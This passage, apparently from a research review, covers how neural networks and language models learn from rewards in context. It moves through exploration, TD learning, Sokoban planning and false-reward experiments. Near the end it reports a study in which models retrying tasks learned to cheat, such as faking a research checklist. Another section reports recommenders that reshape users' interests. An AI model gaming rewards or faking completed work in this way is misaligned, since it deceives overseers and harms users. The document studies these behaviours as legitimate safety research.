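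The second condition, the martingale property, is that a learner must not expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. In the two-task bandit from earlier, the belief that A is the good arm is 0.8 after one win on A. Another pull on A wins with probability 0.68, which raises the belief to 16/17, and loses with probability 0.32, which lowers it to 0.5. The average is

$$0.68\times\tfrac{16}{17}+0.32\times0.5=0.8$$

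which is the belief the learner started with. A posterior sampler chooses A with a probability equal to this belief, so its action probabilities must also stay the same on average. To test this, a network has to generate imagined continuations, including rewards. The original Decision-Pretrained Transformer predicts only actions, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that also predict rewards.

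The original network failed every test of the first condition. Chen and colleagues' tables list p-values, some below 10⁻³⁰⁰, but with 5,000 contexts per test even a small deviation gives a tiny p-value. Their test statistic T² can be converted into an effect size, the average shift in the action probabilities measured in standard deviations of that shift:

$$d=\sqrt{T^2/N}$$

After 50 pulls by a random policy in five-armed bandits with continuous payoffs, sorting gave a p-value of 2.88 × 10⁻¹¹². This corresponds to a T² of about 525 and, with N = 5,000, to d = 0.32. Across all the five-armed tests, d was at least 0.27 and sometimes above 0.5. In the ten-armed tests, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.30. Here d measures how consistent the shifts were across contexts, not how many percentage points an arm's probability moved.

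Sorted contexts, with hundreds of pulls and all the low rewards first, almost never occur in training. So this test shows that the network is not a posterior sampler on every context, though it may be closer to one on ordinary contexts.

The martingale test avoids this problem by using continuations that the network generates itself, but it suits one variant better than the other. One variant learns to predict the best arm together with that arm's reward. When it simulates pulling an arm, it therefore generates a reward typical of a best arm, which can make its predictions drift even if it has learned its training data perfectly. This variant failed every time. The other variant learns to predict the next pull and reward in records of Thompson sampling, so its failures are more informative. It failed in all but two of the settings, although several of its deviations in bandits with win-or-lose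 payoffs were only about 0.05 standard deviations. In bandits with continuous payoffs, it performed almost as well as Thompson sampling despite the violations.

Chen and colleagues also built versions that ignore the order of the context. These passed the sorting test automatically but still failed the others, so sensitivity to order is not the main cause.

These findings are compatible with those of Mikulik and colleagues, who tested recurrent networks on much shorter trials. They asked how close the networks came to the ideal, while Chen and colleagues looked for any systematic deviation. Mikulik and colleagues also scored behavior on bandits by reward alone, because a bandit can have several optimal policies. A deviation that did not reduce reward would not show up in that score.

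### Temporal-difference learning inside Transformers

A network might instead use a standard reinforcement learning rule. The usual candidate is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which estimates the value of each state, meaning the discounted reward that will follow it. After each step it computes the TD error

$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

and raises V(s) by αδ. Here r is the reward, s' is the next state and α is the learning rate. Suppose state A always leads to B, and B always leads to a reward of 1 and the end of the episode. With α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and all values starting at 0, the first pass raises B's value to 0.5 and leaves A's at 0. On the second pass, the error at A is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so A's value rises to 0.225. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, describes how recordings of dopamine neurons show a similar signal, which moves backward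 from a reward to the events that predict it.

Mathematicians have proved that a Transformer can carry out this rule with fixed weights. In earlier proofs, each layer performs one update. Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, showed that a single layer is enough if the network can write out intermediate results. Their "chain of thought" consists of vectors, not words. The prompt contains a record of n steps and a first guess w₀, and the network repeatedly appends a better guess:

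$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,\frac{\delta_1x_1+\delta_2x_2+\dots+\delta_nx_n}{n}$$

The vector x_j describes the state at step j of the record, and its dot product with w is the estimated value of that state. The TD error at step j, δ_j, is calculated with the old guess, so each new guess is one TD update averaged over the whole record. The guess's error shrinks by at least a constant factor with each update until it reaches a limit set by the amount of data.

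Xie and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions and as the number of steps grows, the weights that implement TD learning reach the lowest possible training loss. Any other method that arrives at the same final estimate would do equally well. But in experiments on a standard test problem, the trained weights came close to the predicted pattern, even though training could change all of them. The results apply to a simplified form of attention and to a network that only estimates how good a given policy is, without choosing actions.

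Language models provide evidence from much larger networks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 70B, which had been trained to predict text, a simplified two-step task with fixed outcomes and told it to maximize reward. Over 30 episodes, it often found the best policy, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance. A model based on temporal difference learning described the 70B model's choices better than one that considered only immediate rewards.

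Demircan and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that describe a model's activations as combinations of a few active features. One feature in the 34th of Llama's 80 blocks had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error, accounting for about a third of the variation. When they switched this feature off, Llama earned less reward and its choices looked less like TD learning. Switching off the feature least correlated with the TD error in the same block did not have this effect on its choices.

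In a second test, Llama predicted the moves of agents that had learned to cross a 5 × 5 grid. Its predictions were better when the prompt showed the true rewards instead of random ones. Switching off four features with correlations of at least 0.75 made the predictions clearly worse.

These interventions are stronger evidence than a pattern of choices because they show that the features affect behavior. However, the researchers chose the features for their high correlation with the TD error, and a feature that responds to unexpected outcomes in general could also correlate with it. The results suggest that Llama computes something similar to TD learning, but they don't show that it carries out the whole algorithm.

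### Planning in Sokoban

The evidence for planning is better in Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, than in the two-step task, because researchers could read the network's plans and change them. Bush and colleagues require a planning agent to form sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let the result influence what it does. Their evidence for evaluation is the least rigorous, because it consists of examples in which the network plans a blocked or inefficient route and then replaces it.

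*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that the network's internal plans predict its actions about 50 steps in advance, and that the plans get longer and better over the first few steps of a level. The network sometimes walks in circles at the start, which gives it more time to compute before it pushes a box. Training rewards this behavior. Bush and colleagues found that the ability to benefit from extra time developed during training together with the internal plans.

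Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) tested whether the network depends on these stored plans. The hidden state has 96 channels, each a map of the board, and they identified 59 that hold parts of a path. When they erased what those channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

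The connections between the path channels encode how each move changes a position on the board. The network has therefore learned part of a model of the game, although its training algorithm was model-free. Strengthening these connections by a factor of 1.4 allowed a network trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level. Memorized responses to familiar boards would be unlikely to solve a level so much larger.

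### Computations and objectives

Most of these findings identify what a network computes but not its objective. A record of wins and losses is just as useful to a network that seeks high payoffs as to one that avoids them. If both put the probability that A is the good arm at 94%, the first pulls A and the second pulls B. The objective is visible only in how a network turns its beliefs into actions, so Mikulik and colleagues' comparison of memory states could not have revealed it. Their comparison of rewards shows that the bandit networks earned high payoffs on familiar tasks. But the reward readings always matched the payoffs on those tasks, so the comparison can't show whether the networks pursued the readings or the payoffs.

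A TD error doesn't identify an objective. In the grid task, the values in Llama's activations matched those of the agents whose moves it was predicting, but this doesn't show that Llama shared their goal. Demircan and colleagues also found TD-like signals when Llama predicted a random walk through a network of 15 points. That task had no reward, and the signals concerned which points would come next.

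The Sokoban studies come closest to identifying an objective. The network builds its paths partly backward from the target squares, and editing a path changes where it pushes a box. This is good evidence that it plans to get boxes onto targets. Pursuit of reward is not a rival explanation, because the network sees only the board. However, this network has no hidden task to learn during a level, so the studies provide little evidence about what an RL² network pursues. They also don't establish what the network treats as a target. Its backward paths start from squares that look like targets, so it would probably plan toward any square with that appearance, even if a box there earned no reward.

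## What exploration reveals about the objective

Ordinary reward maximization leads a network to pass up a sure reward and try something unfamiliar whenever information from early in a trial helps it earn more later, as in the eleven-armed bandit described earlier. The network can therefore look curious even if finding things out is not one of its goals. How much exploration is worthwhile depends on how much of the future reward counts.

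### How the horizon determines exploration

Suppose a bandit has a safe arm, which always pays 0.5, and an unknown arm. In 30% of tasks the unknown arm pays 1 on every pull, and in the rest it never pays anything, so one pull reveals which kind it is. Over T pulls, a player who never tries it earns 0.5T. A player who tries it first and then stays with the better arm earns on average

$$0.3\,T+0.7\times0.5\,(T-1)=0.65\,T-0.35$$

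The first term covers tasks where the unknown arm gives a reward, and the second covers tasks where it doesn't and the player goes back to the safe arm.

| Pulls in the trial | Total, never trying | Total, trying first | Last pull only, never trying | Last pull only, trying first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
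| 10 | 5.00 | 6.15 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Trying the unknown arm is worthwhile only in trials of three or more pulls if every pull counts, but two pulls are enough if only the last one counts, because a disappointing first pull then doesn't lower the score. The arms and payoffs are the same throughout the table.

For the same reason, an ideal agent can stop exploring partway through a trial while some things are still unknown. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, built a maze with three goal locations that look alike. Each gives +1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise −1, with the same result on every visit, and the agent can collect only one of these rewards per episode. If n episodes remain after the current one, a first visit to a location is worth −0.4 + 0.3n, because the agent loses 0.4 on average now and has a 30% chance of being able to earn 1 in every later episode.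 In a trial of four episodes, a first visit is worth 0.5 in the first episode, 0.2 in the second and −0.1 in the third. An ideal agent that has received −1 at two locations therefore doesn't visit the third, though an agent that valued knowledge for its own sake might, since it would know as little about that location as it did about the first.

### Why training can miss exploration that pays

Even when exploring would raise the total reward, training may not produce a network that explores. Exploring helps only if the network then makes good use of what it found, and an untrained network doesn't. Suppose that after trying the unknown arm, a network picks the better arm with probability q on each later pull. Each of those pulls then earns 0.15 + 0.5q on average. If the network chooses at random (q = 0.5), that is 0.4, while the safe arm earns 0.5, so trying the unknown arm lowers the total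 however long the trial is. In a ten-pull trial, q has to exceed about 0.74 before trying the unknown arm beats always taking the safe one.

Early in training, the outer learner therefore pushes the network toward the safe arm. A network that rarely tries the unknown arm gets little practice at using what it finds there, so q stays low. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem.

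Norman and Clune showed how badly RL² can fail to explore, using a ten-armed bandit with trials of 100 pulls. The first arm always pays 0.5. The other arms' average payoffs vary around 0, but can be well above 0.5. Four of the five RL² networks learned to pull only the first arm and earned exactly 50, and the average across all five was 56.1. Thompson sampling earned 123.3. When the first arm paid 0 instead of 0.5, RL² earned 117.9. Raising that arm's payoff therefore cut RL²'s earnings by about half, even though it cannot lower the best possible total.

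The same thing happened in two harder environments. One was a 9 × 9 grid with invisible treasures and traps worth between −4 and 2. The agent loses 1 on average the first time it finds an object, and only a third of objects are worth going back to, so it takes more than three returns to make up for the first visit. Over ten episodes, RL² networks hardly moved and earned 0.2. In the maze with three goal locations, they learned to turn on the spot and earned exactly 0, while the best possible average is 0.64. More training didn't help on the grid, where HyperX, a method that gives a bonus for visiting new states and gradually removes it, ended up near zero even when it trained ten times as long.

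A lack of exploration is poor evidence that a network was trained only for immediate reward, or that it dislikes risk. A network can pull the safe arm 100 times even though the outer learner scored it on the total reward over all 100 pulls. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, according to its developers, always maximized the reward of the current episode. Norman and Clune suspect that it is similarly limited, and that its success may depend on tasks that don't require giving up reward in one episode to earn more later.

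### Changing or splitting the objective

*Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Stadie, Yang and colleagues, 2018) used the version of the meta-training objective, mentioned earlier, that excludes rewards from the first few episodes of a trial. In its method, E-RL², the network still receives those rewards as inputs. As in the last-pull columns above, a bad result while exploring doesn't lower the objective.

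They tested it in Krazy World, a grid game in which the meaning of the colors and the effects of the moves can change from task to task. RL² networks typically found one goal square and then stopped exploring, while E-RL² networks reached the highest final scores. The comparison favors E-RL² somewhat, because the researchers measured performance only after three exploratory episodes, whereas RL² had trained on the reward of every episode. A drawback of E-RL² is that ignoring rewards leaves the outer learner with a sparser signal, as *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out.

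E-RL² also separates the reward a network observes from the reward that counts in training, which are identical in RL². A network that tried to get high observed reward in every episode would gather less information and score worse, so training discourages this simple kind of reward seeking. It does not discourage seeking high observed reward only in the later episodes.

Liu and colleagues went further and gave exploration a reward of its own. Their method, DREAM, works as follows:

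1. Give each training task an ID. Train an exploitation policy that receives a code z, which a network computes from the ID. A penalty on the information in z removes whatever doesn't help the policy earn reward.
2. Train a separate exploration policy to produce experience that reveals z.
3. On a new task, run the exploration policy for one episode, estimate z from the record, and give the estimate to the exploitation policy.

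The exploration policy's reward at each step is, averaged over z,

$$r^{\text{exp}}_t=\log q(z\mid\tau_{t+1})-\log q(z\mid\tau_t)-c$$

Here τ_t is the record of the exploration episode up to step t, q is a learned estimate of the probability of z given that record, and c is a small penalty per step. Suppose a robot cook has to find ingredients that are equally likely to be in any of four cupboards in a new kitchen. Opening the right cupboard raises the probability of the correct answer from 1/4 to 1, which earns log 4 ≈ 1.39, minus c. Learning the color of the walls earns nothing, because z does not include it.

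DREAM's exploration policy is therefore trained to gather information. Liu and colleagues proved that DREAM's two policies together earn the highest possible return in the later episodes, assuming sufficiently expressive networks, enough training data and an exploration episode long enough to reveal everything relevant. A perfectly trained E-RL² network would earn just as much under the same conditions. So two systems can explore equally well even though one was trained to gather information and the other only to earn reward afterward. In practice DREAM learned much more easily, and its returns were 90% higher than those of earlier methods, including E-RL², on tests such as 3D visual navigation.

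First-Explore, Norman and Clune's method, also splits the objective but doesn't need task IDs. It trains two policies, which share one network but have separate output layers. The exploit policy learns to maximize reward in a single episode. The explore policy learns to produce episodes after which the exploit policy gets more reward than it has so far. Neither policy trains on the total reward over a trial. After training, the researchers try different numbers of exploratory episodes and keep the number that gives the highest total.

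| Test | RL² | First-Explore |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with a safe arm, 100 pulls | 56.1 | 127.7 |
| Hidden treasures and traps, ten episodes | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Maze with three goal locations | 0 | 0.47 |

First-Explore trained for longer than the other methods on the grid and the maze, but Norman and Clune report that the others had stopped improving on those tasks. A more serious drawback is that negative rewards barely restrain the explore policy. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef that endangers people by trying a new recipe, despite negative rewards for doing so. They suggest adding a safety penalty to the explore policy's training.

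Algorithm distillation can produce exploration without any reward horizon, because its loss only measures how well the network predicts the source algorithm's next action. An ideal imitator therefore explores only if the source does. If the source tries every arm once, as UCB does, the imitator does too. In the two-pull version of the horizon example, it would then earn 0.8 on average, although pulling the safe arm twice earns 1.

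### Exploration in language agents

In December 2025, Jiang and colleagues published LaMer, the method described earlier that trains an agent over repeated attempts. They used the open model Qwen3-4B and weighted each later episode 0.6 times as much as the one before. Their strongest baseline was GiGPO, which trains on single episodes. Both methods used 24 episodes per task in each update. GiGPO ran them as 24 separate attempts, and LaMer ran them as eight trials of three episodes each. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent solved within one, two or three attempts. WebShop is a simulated shopping site.

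| Environment | Method | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Minesweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| WebShop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

LaMer does worse on the first attempt in Minesweeper and WebShop, but its objective allows for that. A trial ends as soon as the agent succeeds, so if a success is worth 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third, LaMer's average score in Minesweeper is 0.441 + 0.6 × 0.223 + 0.36 × 0.080, or about 0.60. GiGPO would score about 0.54. The weaker first attempts also appear where the horizon explanation predicts them. Minesweeper and WebShop hide information that an early attempt can uncover, while a Sokoban player sees the whole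 board and has nothing to gain from sacrificing an attempt. LaMer's first attempts could also be weaker because it trained on only a third as many of them per update, but it trained on equally few in Sokoban, where its first attempts were no worse.

The improvement over three attempts is weaker evidence of learning than it looks. The measure counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, so an agent that simply varied its attempts would also improve. If every Minesweeper board were equally hard, three independent attempts with a 44.1% chance each would solve 82.5% of them, more than LaMer did. Boards differ in difficulty, so independent attempts would solve fewer, but it isn't clear how many fewer. Jiang and colleagues did find that LaMer's attempts were more varied than those of conventionally trained agents. Their tests of the agent's memory are better evidence of learning. The agent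 solved 80.5% of Minesweeper boards when it kept only its written reflections on earlier attempts, compared with 69.5% when it kept only the record of its moves.

The discount between episodes also had an effect: 0.6 worked best in Sokoban and WebShop, while 0.9 worked better in Minesweeper. The horizon example shows how the discount can change exploration. If a trial has three pulls and each counts γ times as much as the one before, trying the unknown arm is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.76, so an ideal agent would explore at 0.9 but not at 0.6.

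In March 2026, Yang and colleagues argued for concentrating on the final episode. Their method, MAGE, rewards each episode for its improvement over the previous one. With R₁, R₂ and R₃ for the task rewards of three episodes, the improvements add up to the last one:

$$R_1+(R_2-R_1)+(R_3-R_2)=R_3$$

This holds exactly only if all the improvements count equally. Yang and colleagues used a discount of 0.6 between episodes, so a reward in the first episode counts fully when the agent earns it, and the next episode's improvement then subtracts 0.6 of it. The first episode therefore keeps a weight of 0.4 in training, and the agent still has some reason to do well in it.

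MAGE also trained Qwen3-4B on trials of three episodes, but let the model reason at length before acting. Its tasks included games against opponents with different habits, where the hidden fact is which kind of opponent the agent faces. Success rates at the end of testing were as follows, in percent:

| Task | GiGPO | LaMer | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 79.7 | 70.3 | 100.0 |
| Sokoban | 71.9 | 68.8 | 77.3 |
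| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 88.3 | 89.8 | 91.4 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 41.4 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
| Kuhn poker | 65.6 | 59.4 | 65.6 |

MAGE started low in some tasks, solving 40.6% of Sokoban levels and 66.4% of WebShop tasks on its first attempts. Yang and colleagues see this as an expected drawback of an objective that gives early episodes little weight. However, they use the same measure of success within several attempts, so the rise across attempts may partly come from retrying in different ways.

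They also tested the reward scheme separately. When they rewarded each episode's full result, as LaMer does, the agent improved by only about 0.8 percentage points across attempts in WebShop. Jiang and colleagues had measured an improvement of 21.3 points there with the same kind of objective. The objective can therefore work in WebShop, and the difference must come partly from the rest of the training setup.

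### When designers don't want the trade

In these experiments, designers wanted agents to give up early reward for later reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied a case where designers don't want this. A news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve by learning what its users like or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the second effect auto-induced distributional shift, meaning that a system's own behavior changes the data it receives later. The incentive to change users is hidden from a learner that considers only its current score, because it won't discover that changing them raises its later scores.

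They built a small test, which they call a unit test, to see when such an incentive stops being hidden. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, for these rewards:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. Like trying the unknown arm, it is worthwhile only if later reward counts, but the agent gains a better situation instead of information. The agent is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. REINFORCE adjusts this number with a discount factor of 0, so each update depends only on the current reward. The agent is meant to be short-sighted, so it passes the test if it learns to defect.

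Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. It runs many such learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Each learner changes its own weights, unlike the inner learner in RL². The rewards and the discount factor stayed the same.

Agents almost always passed without the outer loop but often failed with it, especially in large populations and when selection was frequent. An agent that cooperates with probability p on every step averages 0.5p − 0.5 per step, which is 0 for a constant cooperator and −0.5 for a constant defector. Each agent's own updates push it toward defecting. But agents that happen to cooperate benefit from it a step later and score higher, so the outer loop copies them.

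In further experiments with REINFORCE as the outer loop, agents learned to cooperate when it maximized reward summed over several steps, but not when it maximized reward over a single step. This fits the horizon explanation. However, population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected agents after every step. Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop also produced cooperation in three of five runs. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from experience, and most of the agent's experience of cooperating came from stretches in which it had also cooperated on the step before. The estimated value of cooperating therefore included rewards that earlier cooperation had produced. This means an agent can give up present reward for future reward even if nothing in its training counted future reward.

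The agent in this test has no memory and no inputs, so it can't plan or represent a goal, and its own learning rule pushes it toward present reward. It sacrifices present reward anyway, so such a sacrifice is not good evidence that a system contains a far-sighted optimizer.

A second test used prediction instead of reward. The learner predicts two random numbers, each with mean zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict on the next step. Learners again usually passed when trained on their own, but often failed when population-based training selected among them.

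Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. Several learners rotate through copies of the environment, so each leaves a copy before its sacrifice there is rewarded. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator then loses 0.5, and the next learner to arrive, a competitor, gains the extra 1. Context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly its original level in both tests. In the worst case, with ten learners and selection after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

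The remedy didn't work well in a simulated news service where showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users gradually left if the service didn't match their interests. Recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner than those without it, but they also changed users' interests and the mix of users more. Among equally accurate recommenders, those with this outer loop caused larger changes only above 60% accuracy, so the problem appeared only in fairly capable systems.

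### What exploration can identify

Stadie and colleagues hoped that future work would lead to agents that "truly *want* to explore" instead of agents that "mathematical trickery" forces to explore. Whether an agent explores in one setting can't distinguish the two, but varying the length of the trial can help. In the horizon example, different kinds of agents would behave as follows, provided they know how many pulls they have:

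| Agent | Tries the unknown arm in a one-pull trial | Two-pull trial | Three-pull trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes total reward | No | No | Yes |
| Maximizes reward on the last pull | No | Yes | Yes |
| Values information at more than 0.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copies a source that tries every arm once | Depends on the source's order | Yes | Yes |
| Got stuck on the safe arm in training | No | No | No |

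An agent that tries the unknown arm in three-pull trials but not in two-pull trials probably values information by how much reward it can still earn by using it. Duan and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their networks' early lead on random environments.

The opposite result is harder to interpret. A network trained only on ten-pull trials may have learned to try unfamiliar arms first, whatever the length of the trial. That habit is ideal in training, but in a one-pull trial it would look just like curiosity. Norman and Clune think a suitable sequence of training tasks could deliberately produce something like this, which they call "an analogue of curiosity". Exploration would then be part of the network's behavioral objective, even though it was only a means to the meta-training objective.

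Varying the trial length can show how far ahead an agent plans, but not which objective it pursues. Even an agent trying to earn as little as possible would try the unknown arm, since that arm has a 70% chance of yielding nothing. It would differ from a reward maximizer only on the next pull, when it would stay with an arm that had yielded nothing. That pull still couldn't distinguish the payoff reading from the reward reading, because payoff and reward always match in an ordinary bandit.

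## What happens when the observed reward is changed

During an RL² network's training, the reward it observes always equals the reward used to train it. Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* proposes a reward side-channel test in which the two can differ after training. During training, the agent receives the reward from its previous step as part of its observation. Afterward, the researcher changes the observed reward and measures how much of the original reward and how much of the new one the agent earns.

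Hubinger suggested giving the agent a memory, so that it can track its reward over many steps, and comparing it with two other agents. One never observes its reward, and the other sees in advance what reward each available action would bring.

Hubinger's predictions depend on how the model represents its goal. He calls it internalization when training writes the goal into the weights, and modeling when the goal refers to something in the model's environment, such as the reward signal. A model with a purely internalized goal should keep earning the original reward, or else get confused and earn little of either. A model whose goal refers to the signal should score poorly on the original reward and well on the new one. Hubinger was most interested in this second result, but it wouldn't settle whether the model is safe, because a model might follow the signal only as a means to some other goal.

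A third possibility is that the model barely uses the signal. The forum post *Physics of RL* points out that a model can learn actions that lead to high reward without representing reward, in the extreme case by memorizing a good action for every training environment. Such a model would also keep its old behavior after the change, so it could easily be mistaken for one with an internalized goal. Removing the signal altogether shows whether the model needed it, and further tests can show what it relies on instead.

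### What a learner that relies on reward would do

The two-task bandit from earlier shows how large the effect should be. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and the learner has to find out which is which. Suppose an ideal learner plays 20 pulls while someone alters the readings but not the payoffs:

| Readings | Average total of the readings | Average total payoff |
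|---|---|---|
| True | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Random, 1 half the time | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Flipped | 15.2 | 4.8 |

With flipped readings, the good arm shows a 1 only 20% of the time and the bad arm does so 80% of the time. The learner would see the same thing if the arms had swapped places, so it settles on the bad arm.

As with the rigged arm described earlier, this mistake doesn't show whether the learner's objective is high readings or whether it only uses them as evidence about its payoff. A network trained by algorithm distillation to imitate the ideal learner would make the same mistake. If flipping the readings hardly changes a network's payoff, the network must be getting its information elsewhere.

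### Language models with false rewards

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on language models in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*. They showed a model its earlier attempts at a task, each with its reward, and asked for another attempt. They used three sets of tasks. Two of them, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, are programming tasks in which the reward is the share of tests the program passes. The third, ScienceWorld, consists of school science tasks in a text simulation that each take many steps.

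In the first experiment, Kwon and colleagues had the open model Qwen-3.5-9B make 50 attempts at each programming task and 10 at each ScienceWorld task, starting with an empty memory. They showed it either the true rewards, flipped rewards (so that the best attempts looked like the worst), random rewards or no rewards. With true rewards, the model clearly did better than without a memory. With flipped rewards, it still did much better than without a memory, and on the programming tasks it did only slightly worse than with true rewards. Replacing the true rewards with random ones, or removing them, made almost no difference. On the programming tasks, the final scores in these two conditions were within 0.04 of the score with true rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1. The confidence intervals are wide enough to allow a modest benefit from true rewards, up to 0.13 in one comparison.

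Each condition in that experiment built up its own collection of attempts, so more than the rewards differed. Kwon and colleagues therefore gave six models the same five attempts at a task and changed only the rewards. With 30 tasks from each programming set, this made 360 pairs of a task and a model:

| Result with true rewards | Pairs |
|---|---|
| No improvement over having no memory | 213 (59.2%) |
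| Improvement, but random or flipped rewards did at least as well | 133 (36.9%) |
| Improvement, and better than with random or flipped rewards | 14 (3.9%) |

This count is a poor measure of how much reward matters. Only 147 pairs improved at all. If the rewards had no effect and scores never tied, true rewards would still beat both alternatives in at least a third of those pairs, or about 49. They did so in only 14, which suggests that many scores tied, and the classification counts a tie as evidence that reward made no difference. In the first experiment, where the memory grew, the same classification labeled half of the MBPP+ improvements reward-sensitive.

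A third experiment measured the effect of reward more directly, by checking how likely Qwen was to reproduce an attempt it had seen. For an attempt τ in memory M on task q, the measure is

$$\Delta(\tau)=\log\pi(\tau\mid q,M)-\log\pi(\tau\mid q,M\setminus\{\tau\})$$

averaged over the tokens (roughly, words) of the attempt. It compares the model's probability of writing τ when τ is in memory with the probability when only τ is missing. Kwon and colleagues applied it to the best and worst of ten attempts, and also counted how often the model actually wrote each one again:

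| Prompt | Δ, worst attempt | Δ, best attempt | Copies of worst | Copies of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | – | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 0.416 | 0.162 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 0.360 | 0.173 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Same, but this attempt's reward flipped | 0.474 | 0.145 | 3.0% | 1.6% |

A value of 0.416 means that showing the model the worst attempt makes each of that attempt's tokens about 1.5 times as likely. True rewards make the model less likely to repeat the worst attempt and more likely to repeat the best one, and flipping an attempt's reward has the opposite effect. The model therefore responds to rewards in the right direction, but the largest change from adding a reward is 0.474 − 0.416 = 0.058, about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt at all.

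The 14% figure depends on comparing a reward with no reward. Replacing the worst attempt's true reward with a false high one moves Δ from 0.360 to 0.474, which is 27% of the effect of showing the attempt. For the best attempt, showing the attempt raised the rate of actual copies by only 0.7 percentage points, and adding its true reward raised it by another 1.2. So in some cases reward matters more than the 14% figure suggests. Still, the model copied its worst attempt more than three times as often when it could see the attempt and its low reward as when it had no memory.

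Some changes unrelated to reward had much larger effects. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised the rate at which it was copied from 3.0% to 13.2%. Labeling every attempt a complete failure reduced the share of answers that copied something from memory only slightly, from 30.5% to about 27%, and an explicit instruction to try something different left it at about 30%.

On MBPP+, attempted programs with shuffled lines or a deliberate syntax error were about as useful in memory as intact ones (average scores of 0.243 and 0.242, against 0.245). Attempts at a different task lowered the score to 0.122. Kwon and colleagues see a parallel with in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt and, as earlier work found, the examples help even when their labels are random. They conclude that learning from attempts and rewards in this simple form is a special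 case of in-context learning and should not count as reinforcement learning.

The weak effect may partly come from using bare numbers. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the ScienceWorld rewards with words ranging from "failure" to "success", flipping them did hurt performance. In *TR-ICRL*, Jiang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) also used words, telling a small Qwen model whether its answers to related questions were right. False messages reduced its accuracy from about 70–71% to mostly below 69%, and the drop was larger on medical questions. Even with false messages, the model did better than it did without the procedure. The model also wrote an analysis of each answer after receiving the message, so a false message could lead to extended false reasoning.

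These results are weak evidence about RL² networks. Kwon and colleagues tested models that had not been trained specifically to learn from rewards in a prompt, and the paper leaves open whether models with such training behave differently. There is good reason to expect that they would, because the outer learner pushes an RL² network to use its readings. A network that ignored them would score no better than chance on ordinary bandits. A language model, by contrast, is trained mainly to continue text, and that training alone favors repeating what is in the prompt.

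### Models that follow reward cues

Other experiments found that information about reward can greatly change a language model's behavior. In an early example, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, let OpenAI models retry tasks that they could complete only by cheating. In one, a model had to edit a checklist so that it appeared to have done research it hadn't. After each failure, the model saw its low reward, reflected on how to do better and tried again. GPT-4o-mini never cheated in 10,000 single attempts, but cheated in 2% of the series of attempts with reflection. Other models almost never cheated on a single attempt, but the best of them did in up to 97% of series.

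It's unclear how much of this came from the reward. The models received an instruction to improve as well as a low score, and each series continued until the model succeeded or ran out of attempts. McKee-Reid and colleagues did not report a version with false rewards. The written reflections may also have contributed, by making the models less likely to repeat a failure they had just explained. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the raw attempts with a written summary of what had gone wrong, copying fell below its level with no memory.

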